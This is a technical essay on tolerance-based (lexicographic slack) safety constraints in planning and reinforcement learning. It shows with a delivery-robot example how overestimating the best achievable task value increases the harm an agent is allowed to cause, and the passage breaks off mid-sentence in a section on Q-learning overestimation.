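# How errors in estimating the best task performance change the harm that tolerance-based safety constraints allow

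## Task value, harm and tolerance

An agent can do damage while carrying out a task. A delivery robot may scrape door frames, and a car driving fast through a puddle may soak pedestrians. Some methods in automated planning and reinforcement learning (where a program learns how to act from numerical rewards) use a tolerance to reduce such damage. The designer decides how much task performance the agent may give up, and the agent does as little harm as it can within that limit. The tolerance is measured down from the best achievable performance, which in most realistic settings has to be estimated. If the estimate is too high, the agent has less room to reduce harm than the designer intended.

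### Policies and their two scores

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (for example, where the robot is and whether it still has the parcel), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward, which is a number assigned to taking an action in a state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy, written π, gives the action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action if the choice is random.

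Chance plays a part in most MDPs, so the same policy can turn out well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. Planners therefore score a policy by its expected total reward from the starting state:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

E is the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows π. The s's and a's are the states and actions at successive steps, and R is the reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For tasks that end at a goal, many authors leave out γ and add the rewards undiscounted.

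When R measures success at the assigned task, V(π) is the policy's task value. A second function can penalize broken vases and dirty carpets, and its expected total under the same policy is the harm, H(π). The best task value, V*, is the highest V(π) that any available policy achieves. Harm does not affect V*, so the policy that achieves it may be the most harmful one available.

Consider a delivery robot with three routes across a building.

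| Route | Task value V | Harm H |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 10 |
| Middle | 90 | 4 |
| Slow | 70 | 0 |

Task value and harm need not share a unit. For example, task value might measure punctuality, and harm might measure scraped paintwork. Here the best achievable task value, V*, is 100, and the robot achieves it by going fast.

### The task-first rule

The task-first rule tells the agent to

minimise H(π) subject to V(π) ≥ V* − δ

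where the tolerance δ is the loss of task value that the designer accepts in exchange for less harm. The literature often calls it slack. In practice the method uses an estimate, V̂, where the formula has V*, but suppose for now that the designer knows V* exactly.

With a tolerance of 10, the robot needs a task value of at least 90. Only the fast and middle routes qualify. The middle route does less harm than the fast one, so the robot takes it, and the harm is 4. With no tolerance the harm would have been 10, and a tolerance of 30 would have let the robot take the slow route and do no harm.

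Randomising doesn't help at a tolerance of 10, because a robot that goes fast two times in three and slow otherwise also averages 90, but its harm averages 6.7. It does help in other problems. *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) gives an example with two paths. The first has a cost of 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the other path has the reverse. With a slack of 0.3, an agent that must pick a single path incurs a cost of 1 on the second objective, while an agent that takes the other path 30% of the time lowers that expected cost to 0.7.

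The task-first rule permits harm in the sense that its constraint sets no limit on it. The rule first excludes policies that fail the task requirement, then minimises harm among the rest. If every entry in the harm column were multiplied by a thousand, the robot would still take the middle route, now with a harm of 4,000, even though a harmless route is available. The designer approved only a loss of 10 in task value, and 4,000 is the least harm possible within that loss.

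The harm-cap rule instead maximises V(π) subject to H(π) ≤ c, where c is a fixed limit, so it does not need an estimate of V*.

If V* is exact, some policy always satisfies the task-first constraint, because the policy that achieves V* does. Miura and colleagues count this as an advantage over fixed limits, which can be so tight that no policy meets them.

### From lexicographic ordering to slack

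The rule grew out of lexicographic ordering, which ranks lists of numbers the way a dictionary ranks words. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines it as comparing the entries from first to last and ranking the lists by the first entry that differs. Mitten and Sobel applied such orderings to sequential decisions in the 1970s, and *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) extended them to reinforcement learning.

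Their running example is Leibniz's ass. A hungry ass stands midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one, somebody may steal the other. Because it is greedy, it stays where it is and starves. As a compromise, Gábor and colleagues propose minimising the number of plates stolen per unit of time, provided the ass eats at least the critical amount that keeps it alive. They express this as an ordering by capping the food score at the critical amount. All policies that keep the ass alive then tie on the first entry and are ranked by the rate of theft.

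Without the cut-off, the second objective counts only when options tie exactly on the first, which can be rare. A strictly lexicographic delivery robot takes the fast route and does 10 units of harm, and it would do the same even if the middle route were worth 99.9.

In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) called a strict ordering of objectives too rigid and added slack, a small permitted deviation from the optimal value of one objective for the benefit of the next. They named the model a lexicographic MDP. They tested it on road maps from ten cities, with a car that can drive itself only on main roads and highways and a driver who may grow tired during the trip. While the driver is alert, the planner puts travel time first, but it can add up to 10 seconds to the expected time to use roads where the car drives itself.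 Once the driver is tired, fatigue becomes the first objective and time the second.

This model allows several orders, so whoever adopts the task-first rule is choosing to put the task ahead of safety. Wray and colleagues' example of a simple lexicographic order has safety as the primary criterion and cost as the secondary one. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) later let the order change with the surroundings, so that a car puts travel time first on a highway and pedestrian safety first in a crowded city street.

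The form of the constraint has also varied. Wray and colleagues' algorithm enforces the slack action by action, and so does *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), which keeps only the actions within a small margin of the best before moving to the next objective. Miura and colleagues instead constrain totals. They minimise the expected total of the last cost while keeping the expected total of each earlier cost within its slack of the optimum. With two objectives, the task first and harm second, this is the task-first rule with costs in place of rewards.

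### Relative tolerance and absolute threshold

The ass's critical amount of food and the driver's 10 seconds are different kinds of number. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) illustrates the difference with two travellers. One wants to arrive at most 20% slower than the fastest possible trip, and the other wants to arrive within 30 minutes. The 30-minute limit comes from the traveller's own needs, such as catching a train. Applying the 20% limit requires knowing how long the fastest trip takes, which depends on the roads.

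For the delivery robot, "at least 90" and "within 10 of the best" pick the same route as long as V* is 100, but they can pick different routes when V* changes. Suppose a new shortcut opens, with a value of 115 and a harm of 12. The relative requirement rises to 105, the fast and middle routes both fail it, and the robot takes the shortcut. Harm triples from 4 to 12, although the customer wants no more than before. Under the absolute threshold, the robot stays on the middle route.

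If every route except the slow one is closed, the relative requirement falls to 60 and the robot delivers without causing harm, while no policy reaches 90. A relative tolerance therefore adapts to what is possible, which is convenient when the designer doesn't know in advance how hard the task will be. But the permitted harm then depends on V*, even when the estimate of V* is correct.

### The box and the rug

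Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein used slack to mitigate side effects, first in a short abstract, *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020), and then in a full paper, *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020). Their agent has to push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible. Its model includes everything needed for that task but omits a rug on the floor between the two places, which the designers overlooked. The quickest path crosses the rug, so the agent dirties it.

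To make the repair, the agent first gathers information about the penalty for side effects, either by exploring or from people who approve its actions, correct them or demonstrate better ones. It then fits a statistical model to predict the penalty in situations it hasn't met. Finally, it plans again, putting the original task first and reducing side effects second, with slack that allows some loss in task performance.

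*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), an expanded account, gives reasons for this arrangement. The user may prefer some dirt on the rug to a delivery that takes ten times as long, and delivery time and the cost of cleaning a rug are measured in different units. A designer could instead subtract a weighted harm from the task value. For the delivery robot, any weight between about 1.7 and 5 would select the middle route. But the designer would then have to state how much delay to accept for each scrape avoided, whereas a tolerance requires stating only how much delay is acceptable overall.

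The experiments used a 15×15 grid as the floor, and every action took one unit of time. Pushing the box over one kind of surface incurred a severe penalty of 10, over another a mild penalty of 5, and elsewhere none. Saisubramanian and colleagues computed the slack by solving the task with all actions available, solving it again with every harmful action disabled, and taking the difference between the two values. This is the smallest slack that avoids the side effects entirely. For the delivery robot it is 100 − 70 = 30. If the task can't be solved without the harmful actions, as when rug covers the whole floor, the procedure returns infinity and the user has to choose a number. The computed slacks were typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task, so the researchers used 15% for the unavoidable cases. The average penalty tended to rise when they cut the slack, to as little as 40%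 of the computed value.

They also point out that the method uses all of the slack even when the last part of it reduces harm only a little. In the delivery robot example, switching from the middle route to the slow one lowers task value by 20 and harm by 4, while the first loss of 10 in task value lowered harm by 6. The rule takes any reduction in harm that fits within the tolerance, without comparing it to the task value lost.

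Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar's 2022 paper covers side effects that are "undesirable, but not safety-critical", that always follow from certain actions in certain states, and that don't prevent the agent from finishing its task. In their 2020 overview of the field, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, they call the slack approach unsuitable for safety-critical consequences because it gives priority to completing the assigned task. Their example of a safety-critical failure is a self-driving car that misses a construction worker's hand signals. In such cases they expect designers to rework the model and test it thoroughly before redeployment. They place a car that splashes pedestrians in the middle of their severity scale, bad enough to need correction but not to justify taking the car off the road.

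The restriction is sound, and it follows from the order of the objectives, not from a weakness in the algorithm. With a tolerance of 10, the delivery robot takes the middle route instead of the slow one, however large the penalty. But nothing in the mathematics rules out a penalty of 10,000, so users are responsible for not applying the method to critical harms.

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020) also makes an assumption about V*. The agent's model may contain no information about rugs, but a policy that is optimal for the task in the model must also be optimal for it in the real environment. Solving the model therefore gives the best task value with negligible estimation error. The paper acknowledges that an approximate solver may fail to find the minimum slack, and says that the agent will still minimise side effects within whatever slack it has. But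 the slack is measured from the best task value, and an approximate solver, or a model that is slightly wrong about the task, gives V̂ instead.

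## How an error in the best value becomes extra harm

Suppose the planner estimates the delivery robot's best task value as 105, when it is really 100. The designer still accepts a loss of 10, so the robot now needs a task value of at least 95. That is only 5 below the true best, which means a 5% overestimate has halved the tolerance.

Write the estimate as V̂ = V* + e, where e is the estimation error, positive when the planner overestimates. The task-first constraint then becomes

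V(π) ≥ V̂ − δ = V* − (δ − e)

The agent behaves as it would if it used the exact V* and the designer had set the tolerance to δ − e, the effective tolerance. This formula assumes that the planner scores each candidate policy correctly and is wrong only about the best value.

The harm curve, h(s), gives the least harm achievable when task value may fall s below V*. With a tolerance of δ and an error of e in the estimate of V*, the designer expects harm of h(δ) but gets h(δ − e), so the extra harm depends on how steep the curve is and how it bends. The results for the task-first rule follow from the standard sensitivity analysis of linear programs, optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes*, also used a generic linear program to study how the optimal cost and policy of a constrained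 MDP respond to changes in its parameters.

### The delivery robot's harm curve

If the robot may choose its route at random, its harm curve consists of straight lines joining the three routes. Harm falls from 10 at zero tolerance (fast) to 4 at a tolerance of 10 (middle), then to 0 at a tolerance of 30 (slow). Each unit of tolerance lost adds 0.6 to the harm between tolerances of 0 and 10, and 0.2 between 10 and 30. Above 30, the harm stays at 0.

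With a tolerance of 10 and an error of +5, the robot takes the fast route half the time and the middle route the other half, so its task value averages 95 and its harm averages 7. With an error of −5, it needs an average task value of only 85, so it takes the middle route three-quarters of the time and the slow route the rest, and its harm averages 3.

| Error e | Required task value | Effective tolerance | Harm, routes mixed at random | Harm, one fixed route |
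|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 85 | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| +1 | 91 | 9 | 4.6 | 10 |
| +5 | 95 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| +10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| +12 | 102 | below zero | no policy qualifies | no policy qualifies |

Underestimates reduce harm but also lower task value. At an error of −5, the robot delivers an average task value of 85 to a customer who was supposed to get at least 90.

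When a robot must commit to one route, harm changes in steps as the error in the best value grows. The tolerance of 10 is only just enough to allow the middle route, so overestimating the best value by 1 sends the robot back to the fast route and raises harm from 4 to 10. Overestimating it by 9 raises harm no further. The planner would have to underestimate the best value by 20 before harm fell below 4.

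Miura and colleagues varied the slack in a search-and-rescue problem, in which a vehicle has to bring a survivor to safety as quickly as possible and, as a second priority, save fuel. Deterministic policies from an older algorithm produced sudden jumps in time and fuel as the slack changed, while optimal randomised policies traded one against the other much more finely. They note that deterministic policies are still useful when people need to interpret what the agent will do. But finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently on every large problem. A designer who insists on a deterministic policy therefore gets sudden jumps in harm as the slack changes, and may have trouble finding out where they occur.

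### Why randomising makes the curve convex

A curve is convex if the straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. For a harm curve, this means that each extra unit of tolerance removes no more harm than the one before. Every harm curve is convex when policies may randomise, however complicated the task.

The proof describes a policy by how often it does things. For each state i and action a, let ρ(i, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state i, with later visits discounted by γ. These numbers together form the policy's occupation measure. Task value is then a sum of rewards weighted by ρ, harm is a sum of penalties weighted by ρ, and the task-first rule becomes a linear program:

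minimise Σ D(i, a) ρ(i, a)

subject to Σ R(i, a) ρ(i, a) ≥ V* − s

and Σₐ ρ(j, a) = β(j) + γ Σ P(j | i, a) ρ(i, a) for every state j, with no ρ(i, a) below zero

D is the penalty for harm, β(j) is the probability of starting in state j, and P(j | i, a) is the probability of reaching j after taking action a in state i. The last line requires visits to each state to equal starts there plus transitions into it. Any ρ that satisfies it corresponds to a policy that takes each action in a state in proportion to that action's share of ρ there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* credits this reformulation of constrained MDPs to Altman's 1999 book.

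Now take two tolerances, s₁ and s₂, and the least harmful occupation measure for each. Average the two measures with weights μ and 1 − μ. The average still satisfies the bookkeeping constraints, because they are linear. Its task value is at least V* − (μs₁ + (1 − μ)s₂), so it qualifies under the averaged tolerance, and its harm is μh(s₁) + (1 − μ)h(s₂). The least harm at the averaged tolerance can't be more than that:

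h(μs₁ + (1 − μ)s₂) ≤ μh(s₁) + (1 − μ)h(s₂)

which is the definition of convexity. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, use this argument for problems with continuous states and actions and bounded rewards. They maximise a reward, so their curve bends the other way and they call it concave. Flipping the signs gives the result for harm.

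The agent can achieve this by using a weighted coin to choose between two deterministic policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that with K added constraints, the optimum mixes at most K + 1 corner points of the set of occupation measures, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. The task-first rule adds one constraint, so the optimum mixes at most two policies. For the robot with an error of +5, the coin is fair and the policies are "go fast" and "take the middle route".

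A neural network of a given size may be unable to represent the required mixture, but Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is small if the network can closely imitate any policy. If the network's action probabilities differ from the target policy's by at most ε in total in every state, the two policies' occupation measures, normalised to sum to one, differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this bound is 100ε, so tasks with long horizons need a close imitation.

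The curve also has its simple shape only when harm ranks directly after the task. In the racing problem that Miura and colleagues tested, time ranked first, changes of velocity second and driving through unsafe places third. They point out that more slack on the first objective can improve the result on the second, which then tightens the constraint under which the planner minimises the third. An overestimate of the best time score could therefore raise or lower harm when harm ranks third.

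### The price of a unit of tolerance

The slope of the harm curve determines what a small error costs. The shadow price, λ, is the extra harm caused by losing one unit of tolerance, or minus the slope of h. Most linear programming solvers return it along with the solution. It gives a lower bound on the harm after an error of any size that leaves the problem solvable:

h(δ − e) ≥ h(δ) + λe

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, derive the general form of this inequality. For the task-first rule it takes two steps. The theory of linear programs guarantees a price λ at which no policy can beat h(δ) by buying its way out of the task constraint. For every policy π,

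H(π) + λ(V* − δ − V(π)) ≥ h(δ)

A policy that satisfies the constraint with the wrong estimate has V(π) ≥ V* − δ + e. The bracket is then at most −e, so H(π) is at least h(δ) + λe.

At a tolerance of exactly 10 the robot's curve has a corner, and every λ from 0.2 to 0.6 satisfies the inequality. Overestimates follow the steep side, so an error of +5 adds 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the intended harm of 4, while an error of −5 follows the shallow side and removes only 0.2 × 5 = 1. The rates 0.2 and 0.6 are the reciprocals of 5 and about 1.7, the limits on the weight that would have selected the middle route in a single weighted score. A tolerance therefore implies an exchange rate between delay and scraped paint, although the designer never states it, and an estimation error changes the harm at that rate.

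The extra harm per unit of error also grows with the size of the harms. If the harms were a thousand times larger, the same error of +5 would raise harm from 4,000 to 7,000, and the designer could not see this from the tolerance or the accuracy of the estimate.

Because the bound is a minimum, it can be too optimistic about large overestimates. Take a tolerance of 20, where the intended harm is 2 and the shadow price is 0.2. After an error of +15 the bound gives a harm of at least 5, but the effective tolerance is 5 and the actual harm is 7, because the error has pushed the robot past the corner onto the steep part of the curve. Convexity supplies an upper limit as well. For errors between 0 and δ,

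h(δ − e) ≤ h(δ) + (e/δ)(h(0) − h(δ))

which in this case is 8. Calculating it requires h(0), the harm of the least harmful policy that achieves the best task value. A planner can find that by solving the problem once more with no tolerance, though it needs V* to do so exactly. A cruder limit needs no such solve: the harm of any policy known to achieve the best task value is at least h(0), and can stand in for it.

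Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, use the same kind of bound to avoid re-solving a constrained problem every time its inputs change, and note that it covers relaxed or tightened thresholds. Their tests changed the distribution of starting states. On 100 random problems with 100 states each, the median gap between the bound and the true optimum was below 0.3%, even for the starting distributions farthest from the original. These results are encouraging, but changing a threshold can move the solution past a corner, as it did for the robot, so a designer worried about large errors should re-solve the problem at several tolerances and plot the curve.

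### Errors that average zero

Suppose the robot works in many buildings, and the planner overestimates the best value by 5 in half of them and underestimates it by 5 in the rest, so the estimate is right on average. The harm is 7 in half the buildings and 3 in the other half. The average harm is therefore 5, although the designer intended 4.

Jensen's inequality, a standard result about convex functions, makes this general. The average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. If E denotes the average over possible errors, and no error exceeds the tolerance, then

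E[h(δ − e)] ≥ h(δ − E[e])

When the errors average zero, the right-hand side is h(δ), the intended harm. Unbiased errors therefore can't lower expected harm. They leave it unchanged only if all the effective tolerances lie on one straight stretch of the curve. At a tolerance of 20, errors of ±5 give harms of 3 and 1, which average to the intended 2. At a tolerance of 10, the same errors put the effective tolerances on either side of the curve's corner and raise the average harm by 1.

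At a corner, the extra harm from an error of ±d is d/2 times the difference between the two slopes. For the robot that is 0.2d, so halving the error halves the extra harm. If the errors average m instead of zero, expected harm is at least h(δ − m) by the inequality, so a systematic overestimate adds harm on top of what the scatter adds.

One tolerance that designers are likely to pick, the minimum slack of Saisubramanian and colleagues, is exactly at a corner. For the robot, it is 30. If the planner later overestimates the best value by 5, harm rises from 0 to 1, and if it underestimates by 5, harm stays at 0. When the two errors are equally likely, expected harm is 0.5. Any scatter in the estimate raises expected harm at this tolerance, because underestimates can't offset the harm from overestimates.

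None of this holds for an agent that must take a single route. With a tolerance of 29, it takes the middle route and does 4 units of harm. Errors of ±2 then give harms of 4 and 0, an average of 2, so unbiased errors reduce the average harm. It would be strange to rely on this, because an agent that could mix routes would have an intended harm of only 0.2 at the same tolerance, and the errors would raise it only to 0.3.

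### Overestimates larger than the tolerance

As the error e grows towards δ, the effective tolerance shrinks to zero and harm rises to h(0), which is 10 for the robot. If e exceeds δ, the constraint requires a task value above V*, which no policy can achieve. With an estimate of 112 and a tolerance of 10, the robot would need a route worth at least 102.

Miura and colleagues prove a theorem that appears to rule this out. Their setting has costs instead of rewards and a goal to reach. They assume that at least one policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state, and that any policy without this property has an infinite expected cost on the first objective. Under these assumptions, an optimal policy exists for any choice of slacks, and it reaches the goal. The proof goes through the objectives in order. The policy that is best for the objectives so far deviates from the latest optimum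 by zero, which is within any slack, so at least this policy remains available for the next objective.

The best policy's deviation is zero because the proof measures it from the true optimum. If the estimate V̂ is too high by e, the best policy falls short of it by e and remains available only if e is within the tolerance δ. The theorem is correct, but its guarantee fails exactly when e > δ. A fixed limit on harm can also be too tight for any policy to meet, but the designer can see that limit. Here the planner computes the limit, so the designer may not see that it is impossible to meet.

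They acknowledge a small version of the problem in their own software. Two of their search algorithms solve the first objective only to within ε of the optimum, and they warn that the resulting policy can leave ε of the slack unused, for an effective tolerance of δ − ε. They set ε to 0.01 when checking convergence, with slacks between 0.1 and 5, and every experiment returned the same values as the exact linear program. An error of 0.01 would be a tenth of the smallest slack and a five-hundredth of the largest.

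The two-path example of Miura and colleagues is a useful second check because its harm curve is a straight line up to a slack of 1. An agent with slack s takes the path that is worse on the first cost with probability s and incurs an expected second cost of 1 − s, so the shadow price is 1 throughout that range. At the intended slack of 0.3, a planner that is too optimistic about the best first cost by 0.1 raises the second cost from 0.7 to 0.8, and one that is too pessimistic by 0.1 lowers it to 0.6. The average of the two is still 0.7, because Jensen's inequality holds with equality on a straight line. An agent that must pick one path instead of randomizing incurs a second cost of 1 in all three cases.

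At an error of 0.3, the randomising agent also incurs a cost of 1, and at larger errors no policy qualifies. The best first cost in this example is 0, so the planner's estimate of travel cost would have to be negative, which a programmer could easily reject. But if both paths took 10 minutes longer, an estimate of 9.6 instead of 10 would look ordinary.

When no policy qualifies, the agent's behavior depends on the algorithm. A linear programming solver reports that the problem has no solution, and someone can investigate. Learning algorithms often give no such signal. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that enforces the constraint on a higher-priority objective with a multiplier, a weight that rises whenever the estimated score is below the required level. The paper's safety experiments put safety first, but the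 method accepts either order. If the task came first and the requirement were out of reach, the multiplier would keep rising until the weight on harm was negligible by comparison. The robot would then go fast, with a harm of 10, as if the designer had allowed no tolerance at all.

### Percentage tolerances

Designers often express the tolerance as a percentage. If the agent may lose a fraction α of the best task value, and V* is positive, the constraint is

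V(π) ≥ (1 − α)V̂ = V* − [αV* − (1 − α)e]

so the effective tolerance is αV* − (1 − α)e. The percentage applies to the error as well as to the true value, and forgives a little of it. With a 10% tolerance and an error of +5, the robot needs 94.5 instead of 95, and its harm is 6.7 instead of 7. No policy qualifies once e exceeds αV*/(1 − α), which is about 11.1 for the robot, compared with 10 under the fixed tolerance.

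When performance is measured as a cost, underestimating the best value reduces the tolerance. If an agent may exceed the estimated lowest cost by a fraction α, its effective tolerance is αC* − (1 + α)e, where C* is the true lowest cost and e is the amount by which the planner underestimates it. For example, if the lowest cost is 100, the tolerance is 15% and the planner estimates 95, the limit is 109.25, so the agent can exceed the true lowest cost by 9.25 instead of 15. The tolerance falls by 5.75, slightly more than the error of 5, because the percentage is also applied to the underestimate.

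Skalse and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance as a percentage of the best value because this is convenient when the scale of the rewards isn't known in advance. But the estimate of the best value can change during training. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, train a set of policies to behave as differently from one another as possible while each keeps a fixed share of the best task value. Their constraint has the same form as the safety constraint, but the goal is diversity instead of low harm. They estimate the best value from one policy that pursues only the task reward, so the estimate changes as that policy learns. Suppose the required share is 90%, the true best is 100, and the task-only policy has so far reached 80. The other policies then need only 72, so their effective tolerance, measured from the true best, is 28 instead of 10.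 It shrinks towards 10 as the task-only policy improves.

### Errors on both sides of the constraint

So far the planner has been wrong only about the best value. It also has to estimate V(π) for each candidate policy, often with the same simulator or the same learned model. Suppose the simulator leaves out a delay at the front door that costs the robot 5 points on every route. It then overestimates the best value by 5, but it also overestimates every candidate by 5. With a shared bias b and a fixed tolerance,

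V(π) + b ≥ V* + b − δ

and b cancels. The robot takes the middle route, which the simulator scores at 95, against a requirement of 95.

With a percentage tolerance, a bias b shared by both value estimates cancels only partly. The constraint becomes V(π) + b ≥ (1 − α)(V* + b), so the effective tolerance is α(V* + b). At α = 10%, a shared bias of 5 loosens the robot's tolerance from 10 to 10.5, whereas an unshared overestimate of 5 would tighten it much more, to 5.5.

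If the simulator instead inflates every score by the same factor, a percentage tolerance is unaffected, because the factor multiplies both sides of the constraint. A fixed tolerance shrinks in true units. If all scores are 25% too high, for example, a tolerance of 10 is worth only 8, and the harm rises from 4 to 5.2. The better form of tolerance therefore depends on whether the errors are closer to a constant offset or a change of scale.

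Skalse and colleagues' algorithm has some of this protection because it uses the same kind of estimate for the required score and for the current policy's score, so a constant bias cancels out. However, it stops updating the required score once that score has converged. Chance error in the recorded score then remains while the current policy's score keeps changing, and the difference acts as e. Their tolerance is a technical device that ensures some policy satisfies the constraints strictly, and they shrink it towards zero during training, so any fixed overestimate left in the recorded score would eventually exceed it.

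If the planner overestimates the best value by e and a candidate's value by d, the constraint allows that candidate a true loss of up to δ − (e − d). If d is the same for every candidate, the errors are equivalent to a single change in the tolerance. If d varies, the effective tolerance differs between policies, so no single point on the harm curve describes the result.

The minimum slack of Saisubramanian and colleagues can also cancel an error in the best value, provided that the planner uses the same estimate throughout. If the planner overestimates the best value by 5, it calculates the robot's slack as 105 − 70 = 35, subtracts this from 105, and still requires 70. Only an error in the harmless policy's value then changes the requirement. If the planner scores the slow route at 75 instead of 70 when setting the slack, the robot must achieve 75, so it takes the middle route a quarter of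 the time, for a harm of 1.

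## Why the best value is misestimated, and in which direction

Overestimating the best value leads to more harm, and underestimating it reduces task performance. The direction of the error depends on how the planner computes its estimate, V̂. Picking the highest of several noisy scores pushes V̂ up, while scoring a policy that falls short of the best pulls it down. A solver that stops early can underestimate the best value if it reports the best solution it has found, or overestimate it if it reports the highest value it hasn't yet ruled out.

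### The highest of several noisy scores

Suppose the delivery robot can choose among ten versions of the fast route, all truly worth 100, and the planner scores each one in a simulator. Each score has a random error that averages zero, with a standard deviation σ of 4. The highest of the ten scores is too high on average, because the version with the highest score is usually one whose error was positive. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score averages 1.54σ above the true value, or 106.2 in this example.

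Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about decision analysis, where analysts rank alternatives by estimates such as net present value. Whoever picks the alternative with the highest estimate should expect its actual value to be lower than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

The table shows how the excess affects the robot's tolerance of 10 when the planner takes V̂ from such a search and makes no other mistake.

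| Equally good candidates | Average excess | Average V̂ at σ = 4 | Tolerance left | Harm at that tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 103.4 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 106.2 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 110.0 | 0 | 10 |

With 100 candidates, an unbiased simulator whose estimates have a standard deviation of 4% can overestimate the best value by enough to use up a 10% tolerance. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates but in proportion to the standard deviation. Cutting the search from 100 candidates to 10 reduces it by 3.9 points, while running the simulator four times as long on each of the 100 halves the standard deviation and reduces it by 5 points.

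Exact ties are the worst case. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three alternatives whose true values lie further and further apart. When they are equal, the winner disappoints by 0.85σ on average. At a separation of one σ the disappointment is 0.54σ, at two it is 0.21σ and at three 0.07σ. (The original paper had 0.22σ for a separation of one, because of a mistake in the simulation, so anyone relying on the 2006 figures will think the problem fades much faster than it does.)

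Disappointment compares the winner's score with the winner's own true value, whereas the error e compares that score with the value of the truly best policy. At a separation of one σ, the analyst picks the wrong alternative 27% of the time and loses at least one σ of true value each time. So the winner's score exceeds the best true value by at most 0.54σ − 0.27σ = 0.27σ on average, or about 1 point for the robot. This bias is small for a planner with a few clearly different options, but large for one that searches over thousands of near-copies of the same route.

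An error that all candidates share doesn't change which one scores highest, so it doesn't add to this excess. When every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the 10-point excess for 100 candidates falls to 5 points.

Errors that aren't normally distributed can produce a larger excess. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) quotes a limit on the excess that holds for any distribution. For M candidates with equal noise, the limit is σ√(M − 1), which some distributions reach. With 100 candidates it is 9.95σ, about four times the excess for normal errors.

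### Optimising over a sample of scenarios

Planners often solve for the best policy directly instead of scoring a list of candidates. They draw a sample of random scenarios, such as 25 simulated days of deliveries, and find the policy that does best on average over that sample. Operations researchers call this sample-average approximation. Its optimum is too optimistic for the same reason the highest noisy score is, because the chosen policy fits the peculiarities of those 25 days.

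Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, proved that when the goal is to minimise an expected cost, the lowest average cost in a sample is, in expectation, no higher than the true lowest expected cost. They also proved that the expected bias never grows as the sample size increases. To show this, they take n + 1 scenarios and form every group of n by leaving one out. A single decision for all n + 1 scenarios can't do better on average than separate decisions optimised for each group, so the larger sample gives an estimate that is, on average, no more optimistic. Optimising for a single scenario, the most optimistic case, amounts to knowing the future before deciding. The proof doesn't require convexity or smoothness, so it also covers an agent that must commit to a single route.

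They then paired this optimistic estimate with a pessimistic one, obtained by testing any single decision on fresh scenarios. The average cost over those scenarios is an unbiased estimate of that decision's true cost, which can't be lower than the best decision's. Apart from sampling error, the true optimum lies between the two estimates.

Their hardest test problem came from telecommunications. The planner expands capacity in a network by setting 89 variables before 86 random quantities become known, and there are about 10⁷⁰ possible scenarios. Thirty optimisation runs, each over 1,000 scenarios, gave an average cost of 9.22. Testing a candidate solution on 100,000 fresh scenarios gave 9.98. If a designer had used 9.22 as the lowest cost and allowed 15% on top of it, the limit would be 10.60. If the true minimum were 9.98, that limit would leave a tolerance of only 6%.

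For the other three problems, 25 scenarios at a time were enough. Mak and colleagues compared the candidate and the optimum on the same scenarios, which cancels much of the noise, and found confidence intervals for the gap no wider than about 0.2% of the cost. For the telecommunications problem, the interval was still 8% wide. Sampling bias can therefore be negligible or use up half the tolerance, and the designer can't tell which from the sample size alone.

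### Q-learning

Reinforcement learning can repeat the mistake at every step. Q-learning, one of its standard algorithms, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves that estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. If the Q-values are noisy, the maximum is too high on average, and the algorithm writes the excess into Q(s, a), from where it feeds into the states before.

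Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of a single step's excess. They assumed that a neural network or similar approximator gets each Q-value wrong by a random amount spread evenly between −ε and ε. With n equally good actions, one update overestimates by

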